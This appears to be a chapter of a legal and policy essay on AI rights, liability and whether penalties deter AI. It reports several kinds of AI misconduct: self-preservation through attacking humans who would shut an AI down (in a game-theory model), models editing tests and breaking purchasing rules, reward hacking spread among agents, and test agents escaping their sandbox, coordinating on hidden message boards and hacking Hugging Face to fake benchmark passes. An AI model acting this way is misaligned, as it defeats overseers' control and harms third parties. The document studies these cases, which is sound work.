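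If an AI fought back against being shut down, the police and perhaps the army would take the developer's side. The AI would therefore have a reason to disable anyone who might intervene. The developer would get most of the benefit of the shutdown, but everyone would share the risk of retaliation.

Salib and Goldstein turn this into a game between two players, humans and AI. A human attack means shutting the AI down, retraining it or controlling it completely. An AI attack means permanently taking away people's power to pursue their own goals. The players choose at the same time, and higher numbers are better:

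| | Humans attack | Humans leave the AI alone |
|---|---|---|
| **AI attacks** | 1,000 each | AI 5,000, humans 0 |
| **AI leaves humans alone** | AI 0, humans 5,000 | 3,000 each |

If humans attack, the AI gets 1,000 by attacking and nothing by holding back. If humans leave it alone, it gets 5,000 by attacking and 3,000 by holding back. The AI does better by attacking in either case, and the same is true for humans. So both attack and get 1,000 each, though they would have got 3,000 each if both had held back. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma.

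Only the order of the numbers matters, and that order follows from four assumptions: a winner can take the loser's resources, fighting destroys some of those resources, attacking is better than having to defend, and a fight between two attackers destroys more than a one-sided attack.

### An AI with nothing to lose

The law usually tries to deter dangerous conduct by threatening punishment. But suppose a legislature made deletion the penalty for an AI that broke into a bank's computers. An AI that already expected its developer to delete it would risk nothing more by breaking in. A fine wouldn't deter it either, because it has no money. Salib and Goldstein cite the economist George Stigler's similar point about capital punishment, that a court can't add anything to a death sentence.

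Salib and Goldstein therefore doubt that legal duties alone would restrain a misaligned AGI. They want the law to let AI own things that a court can take away, so that it has a reason to obey that doesn't depend on its training. O'Keefe and colleagues instead want developers to train AI to obey the law.

The argument covers fewer cases than it might seem to, because an AI without rights can still have something to lose. Even if it owned nothing, it might expect to keep running for years if it behaved well. A developer could also promise it more computing time for good behavior, but Salib and Goldstein answer that the developer could break the promise and the AI couldn't sue. Alexander and colleagues report that Ryan Greenblatt and Kyle Fish have tried something similar on a small scale, donating to a charity of Claude's choosing to give it an incentive. Alexander and colleagues think such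 incentives might be more stable if Claude could hold assets in its own name. So rights may still be useful because they make promises to an AI more reliable.

### How trade changes the game

Humans and AI could sign a contract not to attack each other, but nobody could enforce it. If either side broke it and won, there might be no court left and nobody to sue. Salib and Goldstein think small, ordinary contracts are more promising.

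Suppose an AI offers a hospital the design for a vaccine in return for computing time. If both keep the bargain, each gets 3. If one takes what it was promised and gives nothing back, the cheat gets 5 and the other gets 0. If neither delivers, each gets 1. Without a court, this is another prisoner's dilemma, so they don't trade. With a court that makes cheats pay damages, Salib and Goldstein assume that if one side cheats, both end up with 2. Each side now does better by keeping the bargain, whatever the other does.

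A gain of 3 is tiny compared with the 5,000 from a successful attack, but an attack can happen only once and trade can go on indefinitely. After 1,667 trades, each side has 5,001. The large game then looks like this:

| | Humans attack | Humans trade |
|---|---|---|
| **AI attacks** | 1,000 each | AI 5,000, humans 0 |
| **AI trades** | AI 0, humans 5,000 | More than 5,000 each |

Attacking is no longer always best, because each side now does better by matching what the other does, whether that is trading or attacking. War therefore remains possible if either side expects it. Salib and Goldstein think the law could help by showing the AI that humans intend to trade. They would grant the rights early, even to AI that humans could easily dominate, because humans would be giving something up, which is more convincing than a promise.

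The AI would need contract rights to make bargains, property rights to keep what it earned, and the right to sue anyone who damaged it, because otherwise people could threaten it into accepting bad terms. It would also need a fair hearing when it sued. Salib and Goldstein would not give it a right to copy itself freely, improve its own abilities or keep its affairs private, because each of these could make it more dangerous. They make no strong prediction about whether letting it vote would make people safer.

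There is some evidence that trade encourages peace among humans. Salib and Goldstein cite research finding that Indian cities with a long history of trade between Hindus and Muslims have less religious conflict today. In a randomised trial, Israelis given the chance to trade Israeli and Palestinian stocks became more likely to vote for peace. But the European powers traded heavily with one another before 1914 and went to war anyway. All of this evidence also comes from trade between humans, who can't copy themselves as an AGI could.

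### Rights based on what an AI is

These rights don't depend on whether an AI is conscious. Other people would give AI rights because of its nature. For example, an AI that could suffer might deserve protection from deletion or cruelty, just as animals are now protected from cruelty.

Salib and Goldstein doubt that such protections would keep people safe. In their model, people respect the protections but still make the AI work mostly for them. If the AI obeys, it gets 1,500 and humans get 3,500. This is stable because the AI would get only 1,000 by attacking, and humans would get only 3,000 by leaving it alone. But a small change in the payoffs can make it unstable. If a successful one-sided attack in the original game is worth 3,999 instead of 5,000, the two sides have only 3,999 to divide. No division works, because the AI needs more than 1,000 to obey and humans need more than 3,000 to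 prefer this to leaving it alone. Any protection for the AI also leaves humans with less, so they have a reason to withdraw it later.

They add that philosophers disagree about what gives a being moral status and scientists disagree about what produces consciousness, so a legislature could easily deny protection to an AI that needed it.

Alexander and colleagues cite Lawrence Solum's 1992 article *Legal Personhood for Artificial Intelligences* as evidence that lawyers have known since at least the 1990s that classifying AI as an object causes problems. They say "giving rights" to an AI can mean either creating a company-like person that is connected with the AI and has whatever rights suit the public, or recognising the AI itself as a person, like a human being. They call this recognition "legal identity", the United Nations' term for the official recognition that starts with a birth certificate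 and ends with a death certificate.

For humans, legal identity brings rights to life, due process and freedom from slavery. A government can't cancel these rights just because they have become inconvenient, as it can with a company's. A company also can't become a human being by gaining more rights, so Alexander and colleagues reject company-like status as a first step towards legal identity.

Alexander and colleagues argue that giving AI a legal identity would keep the law consistent, and they leave aside whether AI can suffer. Suppose a woman marries her companion robot and they adopt a child. If the robot is still legally an object, it can't consent to the marriage or sign the child up for a school trip. Alexander and colleagues point out that mixed legal statuses have caused trouble before. From 1918 many Canadian women could vote in federal elections, but until a court ruling in 1929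 they did not count as "persons" who could sit in the Senate. American law treated slaves as persons for some purposes and property for others, with far worse results.

The marriage example is less convincing than the history. A legislature could consistently refuse to let anyone marry a robot, as it now refuses to let anyone marry a car. The ban would be consistent even if public pressure made it hard to keep, as Alexander and colleagues expect.

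Alexander and colleagues would still class today's AI as objects, partly because it is hard to tell one copy or version of an AI from another. Company-like status would avoid that problem but add little, since AI developers can already set up as many subsidiaries as they like. They tentatively favour legal identity only for a small class of future AI with sufficiently human-like abilities, which legislatures and courts would have to define.

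In common law countries, judges have developed much of the law of persons case by case, so they could face such questions before a legislature acts. Alexander and colleagues cite *The Ethics and Challenges of Legal Personhood for AI* (2024), by the former federal judge Katherine Forrest, when they note that American law reserves some rights, such as voting, for natural persons. Salib and Goldstein don't expect judges to enforce an AI's contracts or forbid its deletion until the written law changes, even if the judges see the advantages.

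The rights that Salib and Goldstein propose are much closer to a company's, which is a problem because their plan works only if the AI can rely on its rights. When they discuss the danger of granting rights too early, they reassure readers that people would unite to override those rights if AI did something frightening. An AI capable of strategic reasoning could foresee that. Legal identity would be harder to take away, but granting it would require the judgments about an AI's nature that they want to avoid. Their best answer is that humans would keep the bargain because trade would be making them rich.

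### Whether the payoffs are plausible

The first game treats switching off a program and starting a war as the same move, although companies routinely retire old models without conflict. Salib and Goldstein accept that AI which people can reliably control poses no such danger, so the game applies only to an AI with a real chance of winning. They also say a ban on building such AI until it is safer might be wise, but doubt governments could carry it out.

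Even if an AI is powerful, its conflict with humans may not be a prisoner's dilemma. Salib and Goldstein mention two alternatives. In the first, both sides prefer peace, but each fears that the other will attack. In the second, each side most wants to avoid a collision, like two drivers racing towards each other. Salib and Goldstein chose the prisoner's dilemma partly because it is the hardest of the three games to escape. Using the hardest game is a reasonable way to test a remedy, but it doesn't show that war is nearly certain without that remedy.

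The game also has only two players, but several companies are racing to build AGI, so a misaligned AI might face other AI systems that sided with people. Salib and Goldstein reply that copies with the same goals would act as one player, and that the first AGI might discourage investment in others. Their point about copies seems right, but their claim about investment is a guess.

Whether trade is worth more than attacking depends on how secure AI rights are. If players discount future gains steeply enough, no number of rounds will make cooperation worthwhile, although Salib and Goldstein write in a footnote that discounting would in general just mean more rounds are needed. Suppose there is a 1% chance after each trade that the relationship will end, perhaps because a new government cancels AI rights. A gain of 3 per trade is then worth only 300 in total, far less than the 5,000 from attacking.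 Trade is worth more only if the chance is below 0.06% per trade, which might be realistic for daily trades but would be very optimistic for yearly ones. These figures are only illustrations, and bigger gains from each trade would raise that threshold.

The model also replaces an attacker's earlier gains with the fixed payoff from attacking. In reality, an AI that had earned 4,000 from trade could attack and keep much of it, so its incentive to cooperate at any moment depends on how much trade is still to come. Salib and Goldstein recognise that cooperation depends on the game having no fixed end. If an AI could see that humans would soon have nothing left to sell, it would have a reason to attack before then.

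### When one side is far stronger

Salib and Goldstein admit that no bargain would restrain an all-powerful AI, but they think an AI would have to be extraordinarily strong before war served it better than peace. It would need weapons that consumed almost nothing, left the world's resources intact and gave people no time to respond. To ensure that war would still harm the AI, they suggest that people could prepare an imperfect off-switch, or a system that would cripple the production of advanced chips in an emergency. Losing those chips would hurt the AI more than people.

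In one example, a war would destroy 20% of all resources, and each side has an even chance of winning the rest. Each side would get 40% on average by fighting, so both prefer any peaceful division that gives them each more than 40%.

Peace can also benefit both sides when they are unequal, but the weaker side gets worse terms. If the AI had a 95% chance of winning, it could expect 76% of the total from war, and people 4%. Both would still do better with peace, but people might have to accept little more than 4%. If they saw this coming, they would have a reason to attack while the odds were still even. By waiting, they could end up with a tenth of what they could expect from fighting now, unless trade had meanwhile made the total ten times larger. Salib and Goldstein believe that trade can prevent this problem because it creates new wealth. It might, but the wealth would have to grow about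 as fast as the AI's advantage.

### Whether people would still have something to sell

Trade requires people to have something the AI wants, even after it can do every job better than they can. Salib and Goldstein rely on comparative advantage, the economic principle that you can gain by hiring someone who is worse at a job than you are. In their example, Alice is a tax lawyer who earns $1,000 an hour and could do her own tax return in half an hour. Betty needs an hour and charges $300. Alice comes out $200 ahead by hiring Betty, because she can earn $500 in the half hour she would have spent on the return.

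They then imagine an AI that wants only to discover prime numbers. It could repair its own servers better than any human, but if chips are scarce, guiding a repair robot would take computing time away from finding primes. It might do better to pay a person to repair the servers. Since there are infinitely many primes, it would always have a better use for that computing time.

The outcome depends on which resource is scarce. People don't need advanced chips to live, but they do need energy. If energy were scarce, the AI would have a reason to do the repairs itself and take the energy that people use. Salib and Goldstein acknowledge this. They suggest that a powerful AI might solve the problem by building fusion reactors, and that the law could stop AI from getting better at particular jobs where people still had an advantage. Such a law would protect people's bargaining power, but they would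 have to give up whatever the AI could have done for them in those jobs.

Comparative advantage also doesn't guarantee that wages will cover the cost of living, or that useful workers will be free. An AI that had defeated people could keep them alive and force them to repair its servers. Humans can exploit the AI in one version of the game, but the AI can't exploit humans in any version. Salib and Goldstein could answer that willing workers are more productive and less likely to sabotage the machines. That is often true, but it protects people much less than the value of their labour suggests.

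### What a rich AI could do

An AI with property rights could spend its earnings on computing power, weapons or political influence. Hoel and Aguirre fear that any right would lead to more rights. Salib and Goldstein worry more that a moderately powerful AI could grow rich enough to stop needing people, and then attack once people had no hope of winning.

Under this proposal, the AI's rights would be conditional on legal duties. It could not buy weapons or political influence, or improve its own abilities without human oversight. It would have to report how it used its computing power and let officials inspect it. A court would base the penalty for a breach on how much the breach helped the AI towards uncontrollable power, since there might be no immediate harm to measure. Secretly buying a small stock of chips could therefore lead to a very large fine.

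These rules resemble those that already apply to companies, and they would help against an AI that still had much to gain from trade. But a fine is least likely to deter an AI that will soon be too powerful for a court to make it pay, so officials would have to detect the breach early, perhaps with the help of other AI.

Salib and Goldstein also reply that, at worst, rights would delay a war that would otherwise come almost immediately. They concede that a later war could be worse, because the AI might be stronger and people might lose their only chance to learn from a failed attack. But it seems more likely that war without rights is possible, not certain, and in that case giving an AI the means to grow rich is a bigger gamble than they suggest.

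### Who would pay for the harm

Salib and Goldstein say little about ordinary accidents. They would welcome new laws that hold people accountable for misusing AI, so they evidently don't mean AI rights to replace human liability. But they don't explain how an AGI and the people behind it would split the damages.

Suppose an AGI drives the bakery's van for pay and has saved $20,000. It carelessly destroys the neighbour's $60,000 conservatory. If the AGI alone is liable, the neighbour gets $20,000. If a court instead puts 70% of the fault on the AGI and 30% on the bakery, and each owes only its own share, she gets $38,000, because the bakery pays its $18,000 but the AGI has only $20,000 of the $42,000 it owes. She recovers everything only if the bakery or the developer is liable for the whole loss.

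Alexander and colleagues argue that holding an AI liable as a person would give victims an extra remedy without shielding its manufacturer from liability. Employers are liable for their employees' wrongs and parents can be held accountable for what their children do, and legislatures could still require insurance or licences.

The law ought to work that way, but it wouldn't automatically. Like the legal actor status that O'Keefe and colleagues propose, personhood would make it easier to hold the bakery vicariously liable. But businesses usually aren't liable for the carelessness of independent contractors, and an AGI free to sell its services to anyone looks a lot like one, so the bakery could end up owing less than it does now. California's AB 316 bars defendants from blaming an AI's autonomy, and a legislature that gave AGI rights would need to make clear that this rule still applied.

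The developer's liability is harder to settle, because the proposal would limit the developer's freedom to delete or retrain the AGI. It would be unfair to make a developer pay for conduct that the law no longer let it prevent. But the developer decides how to train the AGI and whether to release it, and the developer could remain fully liable for defects that result from those decisions, however independent the AGI later became.

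## Whether an AI can be deterred, punished or blamed

If an AGI had savings, a court could use them to compensate the neighbour whether or not the AGI cared. Salib and Goldstein also expect that the risk of losing its savings would make an AGI behave better. Whether they are right depends on what a sanction (a penalty or other burden the law imposes for a wrong) is meant to achieve. Lawyers generally recognise five purposes: compensating victims, preventing the offender from repeating the offence, deterring offences in advance, reforming offenders, and retribution (giving wrongdoers what they deserve). Sanctions on an AI may serve some of these purposes but not others.

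### Compensation and prevention

Compensating victims requires only money that a court can reach, and preventing further harm requires only control over the machine. If a driverless van keeps hitting walls, officials can order it off the road. They may also have to stop every other van with the same software, because the others will probably make the same mistake. Product recalls like this are ordinary, although nobody would detain a person just for being similar to a careless driver.

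Sanctions are harder to target when an AI model can run as many copies. Krook (2026), in *The AI Criminal Mastermind*, points out that if the law penalises one instance (a single running copy of a model), the user can open a new chat window and commit the same crime again. If the law penalises the whole model, the penalty also falls on "innocent" instances. Their innocence matters if the aim is to give wrongdoers what they deserve, but much less if the aim is to stop accidents. Withdrawing a model that millions of people use would still be expensive.

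### Deterrence by calculation

The threat of a sanction can deter only something that foresees the sanction, connects it with the act it is considering, and has goals that the sanction would set back. None of this obviously requires consciousness. Arbel and colleagues argue that competent AI agents will avoid a harmful act if the sanction would, on balance, impede their goals, whether or not they feel anything.

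Nerantzi and Sartor (2024), in *‘Hard AI Crime’*, develop this idea for criminal law. A "hard AI crime" is something an AI does intentionally that would be a crime if a human did it, and for which no human is guilty. In their main example, a firm tells an AI trader to maximise profit, and the trader discovers spoofing, which means placing large orders it intends to cancel. Prosecutors could blame Navinder Sarao, who spoofed American markets before the "flash crash" of 2010, because he had chosen the strategy himself, whereas no human chose the AI trader's strategy. Nerantzi and Sartor care about the trader's intention because it shows that the spoofing resulted from a calculation, which a penalty could change, though they don't think the intention makes the trader guilty.

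Suppose spoofing is worth 10 units to the trader if undetected and 8 if detected, because detection hurts the firm's reputation. Honest trading is worth 2. If the chance of detection is 20%, spoofing is worth 9.6 on average, so the trader spoofs. A fine of 100 lowers that to −10.4, so the trader stays honest. Any fine above 38 would be enough. But if the trader, like the bakery's price-fixing agent, hid the evidence and cut the chance of detection to 5%, spoofing would be worth 4.9 even with a fine of 100, which is still more than honest trading.

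Larger fines would solve that problem, but Nerantzi and Sartor oppose unlimited ones because courts sometimes make mistakes and an agent may occasionally have a good reason to break the law, as people do in emergencies.

The AI trader counts the gains and losses of the firm that uses it, so fining the firm has the same effect as fining the trader, which needs no bank account. But somebody must first have built it to treat legal penalties as costs, so in practice this way of deterring AI puts a duty on humans. Nerantzi and Sartor would require businesses to build their agents this way or give them legal rules they cannot override. Researchers at the Max Planck Institute for the Study of Crime, Security and Law take a similar view, and would punish only people who fail to install such a mechanism or who delegate carelessly.

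Nerantzi and Sartor also acknowledged in 2024 that agents that calculate this way were still rare. Most of today's agents run on language models, which have no explicit table of costs and benefits, so only experiments can show whether penalties affect them.

### Models facing fines and auditors

In *Why Do AI Agents Break Rules?*, Okamoto, Erol and Erol (2026) tested how fines affect the choices of twelve language models. Each model played a company's purchasing assistant and had to choose a supplier of toner cartridges. A state environmental rule required certified suppliers for purchases over $1,000. The cheapest supplier charged $2,800 but had no certificate, and the cheapest certified one charged $5,200. The researchers varied what the models knew about fines and made each request 25 times.

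When the prompt stated the rule firmly and didn't mention a fine, ten of the twelve models always complied. Adding that an audit was unlikely and the fine was $2,400 made seven of the twelve comply less often. Gemini 3 Flash's compliance fell from 100% to 34%, but it was 100% again when the fine was $7,200 and an audit was likely. In another version, the prompt mentioned a regulation without stating what it required. The small fine lowered compliance in half the models in that version, and Kimi K2.5's compliance fell from 93% to 40%.

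Okamoto and colleagues compare this to a study of daycare centres, in which parents collected their children late more often after the centres introduced a fine, apparently because they saw it as a price. The sums fit that explanation, since obeying the rule cost the company at least $2,400, while the researchers estimated that the small fine would cost $480 on average and the large one $5,760. Gemini behaved rather like the calculating trader, but only once the prompt gave it a price. A legislature could therefore get less obedience from models like this by setting low fines than by setting none.

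The fine in this experiment seems to fall on the company, so the results show that some models weigh their employer's money against a rule, but not whether a model would protect money of its own. Other pressures could matter far more than the fine. When an employee said the order was urgent, and the prompt mentioned the regulation only neutrally along with the small fine, every model's compliance fell to 9% or less.

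In *Pressure, Context, and Machine Self-Control*, Ozer and Nti (2026) tested whether the risk of getting caught would deter AI models from cheating. They gave five models 20 small programming tasks, each with one test that contradicted the written specification. A model could pass every test only by cheating, either by editing the faulty test or by changing its code to fit that test. In half of the 600 runs, the prompt warned that a human auditor would review every change.

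Overall, the warning had no statistically reliable effect. It seemed to work on OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, whose cheating fell from 97% to 75%, but not on DeepSeek V4 Pro or Qwen3.7-Plus. Two Claude models never cheated. When DeepSeek cheated, its written reasoning mentioned possible detection in 53% of runs with the warning and 18% without it. DeepSeek could evidently foresee a review and connect it with what it was doing, but it cheated about as often as without the warning. Perhaps the warning didn't deter it because the prompt didn't say that the auditor would do anything to a model that cheated.

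Some of Ozer and Nti's prompts also threatened the model with shutdown, but as a source of pressure, not as a penalty for cheating. Their results therefore can't show whether the prospect of deletion deters a model from cheating.

A clearer instruction did end the cheating. When Ozer and Nti told the models that the specification took priority over the tests and that reporting a conflict was acceptable, none of them cheated in 280 further runs. An operator can write such an instruction with almost no effort. That is a good reason to hold operators liable when they leave an obvious conflict unresolved, though they can't foresee every conflict.

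Penalties may work better on an AI that can learn from repeated punishment. *Beyond Supra-Competitive Outcomes* (2026) describes simulated trading agents that settled into a pattern more profitable than competition. When one agent broke the pattern, others tended to punish it by selling more. Such breaks became more frequent until about the 18,000th episode of training and then declined, which is consistent with deterrence. But a court can't punish the same agent thousands of times, and the punishments in the simulation supported something close to a cartel.

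### Penalties on other agents

Among humans, a penalty is also meant to deter people who only hear about it. In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) came close to testing this in AI agents, with 17 experiments on about 20,000 of them. The agents had programming tasks with a faulty test and were told not to cheat to pass it. Of the agents working alone, 7% cheated, compared with 94% of those that saw the system accept a teammate's cheating.

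Rejecting cheats did little to stop other agents from cheating. In one experiment, an AI reviewer approved only 1 of 172 cheats, but 59 of the 172 agents that then saw a cheat also cheated. In another, 96% of agents copied a cheat that the system had accepted. That share fell to 68% when the record also showed that an audit had reversed the acceptance and that the cheating teammate "was penalized".

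That drop might be deterrence, but agents also learned from the added line that the cheat had failed in the end, and the line didn't specify the penalty. Rejection is a weak sanction, since the agent loses only credit for the task. Other agents can also still learn from a rejected cheat how to pass the faulty test. Vaid's results suggest that catching offenders isn't enough to stop imitation, but they don't show that a serious penalty would fail. Most of the agents also ran on one OpenAI model, whereas Claude Opus 5.5 saw an accepted cheat in 84 cases and reported the faulty test every time.

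News of a penalty had a bigger effect on some of the purchasing assistants. Okamoto and colleagues found that Grok 4.1 Fast obeyed the environmental rule 8% of the time when it faced only the small fine, and 92% when it also learned that another company had been fined. GLM 4.7 Flash's compliance hardly changed.

Krook suggests that online platforms could make agents read a notice of the penalties given to earlier agents before letting them in. These experiments give the idea some support, at least for certain models. The notice would also reduce the problem of copying, because every new copy would read it.

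Giving AI agents clear responsibilities may help without any penalty. In *Aligning AI Teams* (2026), Srinivasan and colleagues found that teams of AI agents could act less safely than a single agent, largely because agents in teams checked less and more often ignored or deflected problems. Naming a safety lead helped, but group chats and mutual criticism did not reliably help. This is a good reason to organise AI teams better, but naming a safety lead is not a legal sanction, so the finding doesn't show that agents would respond to one.

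### Reform by retraining

A developer can retrain a model without its consent, whereas human offenders have to cooperate in their own reform. In *Teaching Claude Why* (2026), Kutasov and colleagues at Anthropic trained older Claude models to advise people on ethical dilemmas, and the models' own misbehaviour fell to about zero on a test of fictional dilemmas. Training models directly on cases like those in the test also improved their test scores, but not their results in separate audits.

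A court that ordered a developer to correct one offence might get an improvement limited to that offence. For example, the maker of the bakery's van could train it on hundreds of pictures of low garden walls, and it might still drive into a low fence. To prevent this, the court would need to require tests with new obstacles. It would also have to address the order to the developer, because only the developer could carry it out, so reform doesn't require the AI itself to be liable. The Anthropic experiments involved no punishment either.

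Sometimes it may be enough to start again with a fresh copy of the AI. In one of Vaid's experiments, 70% of agents cheated again on a new problem if they had seen a cheat accepted earlier in the same conversation, compared with 32% of agents that had not seen one. When a fresh agent took over with only the first agent's notes, the rate was 39%, so most of the bad influence disappeared without any change to the model.

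### What makes someone fit to blame

Retribution requires more of its target than the other purposes do, because the target has to deserve it. Besides the knowledge and control that Matthias's argument depends on, philosophers usually require an ability to respond to reasons, including moral ones. Intention isn't enough, since a toddler can take another child's toy on purpose without deserving punishment. Nerantzi and Sartor think a profit-maximising agent is similar, because it may respond to reasons of self-interest but not to moral reasons.

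The coding experiments make this less clear, because most people would blame a human programmer on the same evidence. When models cheated in Ozer and Nti's tasks, their reasoning identified the conflict between the test and the specification 97% of the time and described their approach as a hack or cheating 34% of the time. They also stopped cheating once the instructions were clear, so they could do the task honestly.

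But a model's stated reasons may have little to do with its conduct. GPT-5.6 Sol rejected dishonest or harmful shortcuts in all 200 hypothetical dilemmas that Ozer and Nti gave it. In the 100 dilemmas that asked it to imagine having human impulses, it gave moral reasons 88 times. It then cheated in 86% of the coding tasks. People who act against their stated principles also deserve blame, but they usually understand the principles they break. It is hard to tell whether GPT-5.6 Sol had a principle or just produced the kind of answer that people with principles give.

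A British criminal case raises the same doubt. Jaswant Singh Chail told Sarai, a companion he had created on the chatbot app Replika, that he was an assassin. It replied, "I'm impressed." In 2021 he got into the grounds of a royal residence with a crossbow, planning to kill Queen Elizabeth II. Krook thinks a human who encouraged Chail as the chatbot did would probably have been guilty as an accessory. But an accessory must intend to help or encourage the crime. The chatbot's approving replies are weak evidence that it had this intention, or even that it understood somebody might die.

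### Whether blame requires consciousness

Someone who deserves blame can normally feel guilty, and a penalty normally makes their life worse. If an AI has no experiences, neither is possible. Krook compares AI systems to psychopaths, who may promise to learn their lesson and then offend again, and says that psychopaths are impossible to punish because they don't feel guilt or shame. But courts do punish psychopaths by sending them to prison, which deprives them of things they value. Psychopaths are conscious, so their lives can go badly. If nothing can go well or badly for an AI, deleting it can't be a deserved punishment.

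Blame is often a demand that someone explain what they did and behave differently. An AI that could do both might be a fit target for this kind of blame, whether or not it felt anything. American and English courts also convict companies, which feel nothing. The comparison is only partly convincing, however. German criminal law has long resisted convicting companies, as Nerantzi and Sartor note, and where courts do convict a company, its managers may feel ashamed and its owners lose money. Convicting an AI with no people behind it would have neither effect.

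Criticism doesn't seem to require a conscious target, but retribution does. This is a problem for anyone who wants to punish AI, because there is no agreed test of whether an AI is conscious. Retribution is pointless if the AI isn't conscious, and if it is, it may have moral rights that make even deterrence harder to justify. Hegel complained that punishing people purely to deter treats them like dogs threatened with a stick. Nerantzi and Sartor avoid this objection by assuming that AI agents have no moral rights, which is plausible for a trading program but might not be for a conscious AGI.

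### The retribution gap

The philosopher John Danaher's *Robots, Law and the Retribution Gap* (2016) describes a mismatch he calls the retribution gap. When a robot does serious harm, people may want to punish a wrongdoer, but the robot isn't a suitable target and the humans behind it may not deserve punishment. Danaher thinks this gap is harder to close than a gap in liability. Insurance can cover compensation, but it can't provide someone who deserves to be punished.

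Nerantzi and Sartor point out that if nobody was guilty, no guilty person has escaped, and a death can be tragic without being a crime. They seem right about justice, though this may not comfort a grieving family much.

Publicly deleting the AI might satisfy some people, but it could distract them from a company whose carelessness did deserve punishment. An inquiry would probably do more good. The AI could provide its logs and perhaps answer questions, but the developer would have to explain why it built and released the system, and could face consequences if the explanation was poor.

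### What would show that AI can be deterred

None of these experiments put a language model's own assets at risk. For a better test, researchers could first find something an agent works to keep, perhaps a budget of computing time it saves for later tasks. They could then give many agents the same rule and the same temptation to break it, and vary only the chance of an audit and the amount of computing time an agent would lose for a breach.

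If the agents can be deterred, they should break the rule less often as the expected loss rises. This should happen even when their users lose nothing, because otherwise the agents may only be protecting their users. The effect should also disappear when the penalty would fall on an unrelated agent with different goals. Asking the models what they would do would not be enough, because GPT-5.6's answers predicted its behaviour badly.

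Test results are harder to interpret when a model suspects it is being tested. In a pilot study by Ozer and Nti, a Claude model with access to earlier conversations asked whether the questions were related to the researcher's paper on reward hacking. A suspicious model might obey every rule, which would make a fine seem to have no effect. It might also break the rules because it assumed the penalty wasn't real. Okamoto and colleagues tried to avoid this by setting their scenario in an ordinary workplace chat.

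Assigning the penalties at random would help, because agents should then suspect a test about equally often with and without them. This doesn't work if the threat itself makes agents suspect a test, which Ozer and Nti suggest as a reason the threat of shutdown made no difference to cheating. Researchers could check for this by giving some agents an equally odd warning unrelated to breaking the rule.

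The most convincing evidence that penalties deter AIs would come from real work. A company could randomly choose some of its AI purchasing agents to lose computing time whenever it caught them breaking a rule. Weeks later, auditors could check all the agents' orders by a method the agents didn't know about. If the agents facing penalties had broken the rule half as often as the others, and new copies of them obeyed it equally well on new tasks, a legislature would have good reason to believe that fining an AI can work. If the company had caught fewer breaches by the penalized agents but the auditors found as many as among the others, the penalties would only have taught the agents to hide their breaches.

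## How each rule would handle the July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. Hundreds of agents took part and no human told them to, so the break-in is a good case for testing the five answers.

Much of what the public knows comes from two investigations. OpenAI published a technical report on its own investigation. For the other, *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) studied the agents' messages and written reasoning for METR and Redwood Research, two organisations that work on the risks of advanced AI. They spent six days at OpenAI and took no payment except free use of its models. But OpenAI chose the dates they could cover and could remove confidential information. They also used GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the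 two models involved in the attack, for much of the reading, and they say they might not have noticed if it had misled them.

### What the agents did and what OpenAI knew

The agents were taking a test called ExploitGym, which measures how well a model can break into software by using a specified flaw. OpenAI had turned off some safeguards to see what the models could do at their best. It meant to keep the agents off the internet and apart from one another. Of the 898 tasks, 198 had never been solved by any model, and some of those were probably impossible. Agents given such tasks tended to look for ways to cheat.

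Warning signs had appeared for weeks. On 12 May, during training, an agent left a note on an internal server asking other agents for a missing file. Other agents found such notes and added their own, turning the server into a message board. Around 26 May, an OpenAI team saw an agent using the board and noticed that agents had reached the internet against the rules. On 27 June, a security alert led staff to an ExploitGym run in which agents were using the board and probing the network. On-call staff advised that the run did not have to stop.

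On 5 July, after the server crashed, staff discovered that someone had taken administrator control of it. OpenAI rebuilt the server, closed the routes it knew about and resumed its cybersecurity tests on 7 July. It says the leaders responsible for handling incidents did not yet know about the message board or how much the agents' communication mattered.

The next day, agents got back onto the internet and started a new board. Wijk and colleagues estimate that about 1,200 agents used it to send more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 joined the attack on Hugging Face. The agents found Hugging Face login credentials that people had left exposed online. Between 11 and 13 July, they used these credentials and flaws in the company's systems to take control of parts of its infrastructure and copy private code and data. They seem mainly to have wanted clues about how ExploitGym was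 scored, so that they could fake a pass.

Hugging Face announced on 16 July that it had been broken into. On 20 July, OpenAI linked its own agents to the attack, and it said so publicly the next day. It then shut down the main model involved and expanded its monitoring. In August it said it would slow model development, according to Insurance Journal's *Alabama AG Launches Probe Into OpenAI After Hugging Face Breach* (2026).

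That main model was a research prototype that OpenAI never intended to release. OpenAI had trained it to be persistent and to work with other agents, and had also accidentally rewarded it for cheating. In one training task, an agent had to recreate a piece of software without seeing the original. It broke into where the original was stored, copied it and received a reward. OpenAI later found that the model had increasingly probed off-limits systems during part of its training.

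### Whether existing law covers it

American hacking laws generally depend on what the defendant intended or knew. The federal Computer Fraud and Abuse Act mainly covers people who intentionally access a computer without authorisation. California's equivalent applies to anyone who "knowingly and without permission" accesses a computer or causes someone else to, as Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofit Sues OpenAI Over Agents' Hugging Face Breach* (2026) explains. There is no public evidence that anyone at OpenAI knew about the attack while it was happening. Some staff knew that agents had reached the internet in May, but that doesn't mean they knew agents would break into another company in July.

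The agents knew more. Their instructions limited them to the specified flaw, and Wijk and colleagues found that the agents recognised the attack as unethical and outside their task but joined in anyway. If a court treated the agents' knowledge as OpenAI's, a breach of the hacking laws would be much easier to prove. The law usually attributes to a company what its employees learn at work, but it treats a program as an instrument, not an employee.

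Negligence requires only that OpenAI was careless about a risk it should have foreseen. OpenAI didn't have to foresee which flaw the agents would use or whom they would attack. It blames "a rare and unexpected confluence of events", and the agents did use flaws in other companies' software that nobody had reported. But by 7 July OpenAI knew that agents in the same kind of test had taken over a server, and a longer pause would have been a small burden compared with the risk. The evidence of carelessness therefore looks fairly strong from 27 June onwards and weaker before that.

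OpenAI says that its current monitoring would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. This suggests that an effective precaution was possible, but American courts generally don't accept later improvements as proof of earlier carelessness. Courts also often reject negligence claims over purely financial losses, so Hugging Face would have a better chance if it could show that the agents had damaged its systems or data.

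### The lawsuits

Hugging Face indicated it would not take legal action. Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology (LASST), a nonprofit, then sued OpenAI in San Francisco on 29 September 2026. According to California Political Review's *Advocates sue OpenAI over Hugging Face hack under California anti-hacking law* (2026), LASST said that, as far as it knew, no AI had hacked LASST itself. It relies instead on California's law against unfair business practices, arguing that it had to divert staff and money to deal with the incident. It wants a court order against further unauthorised access.

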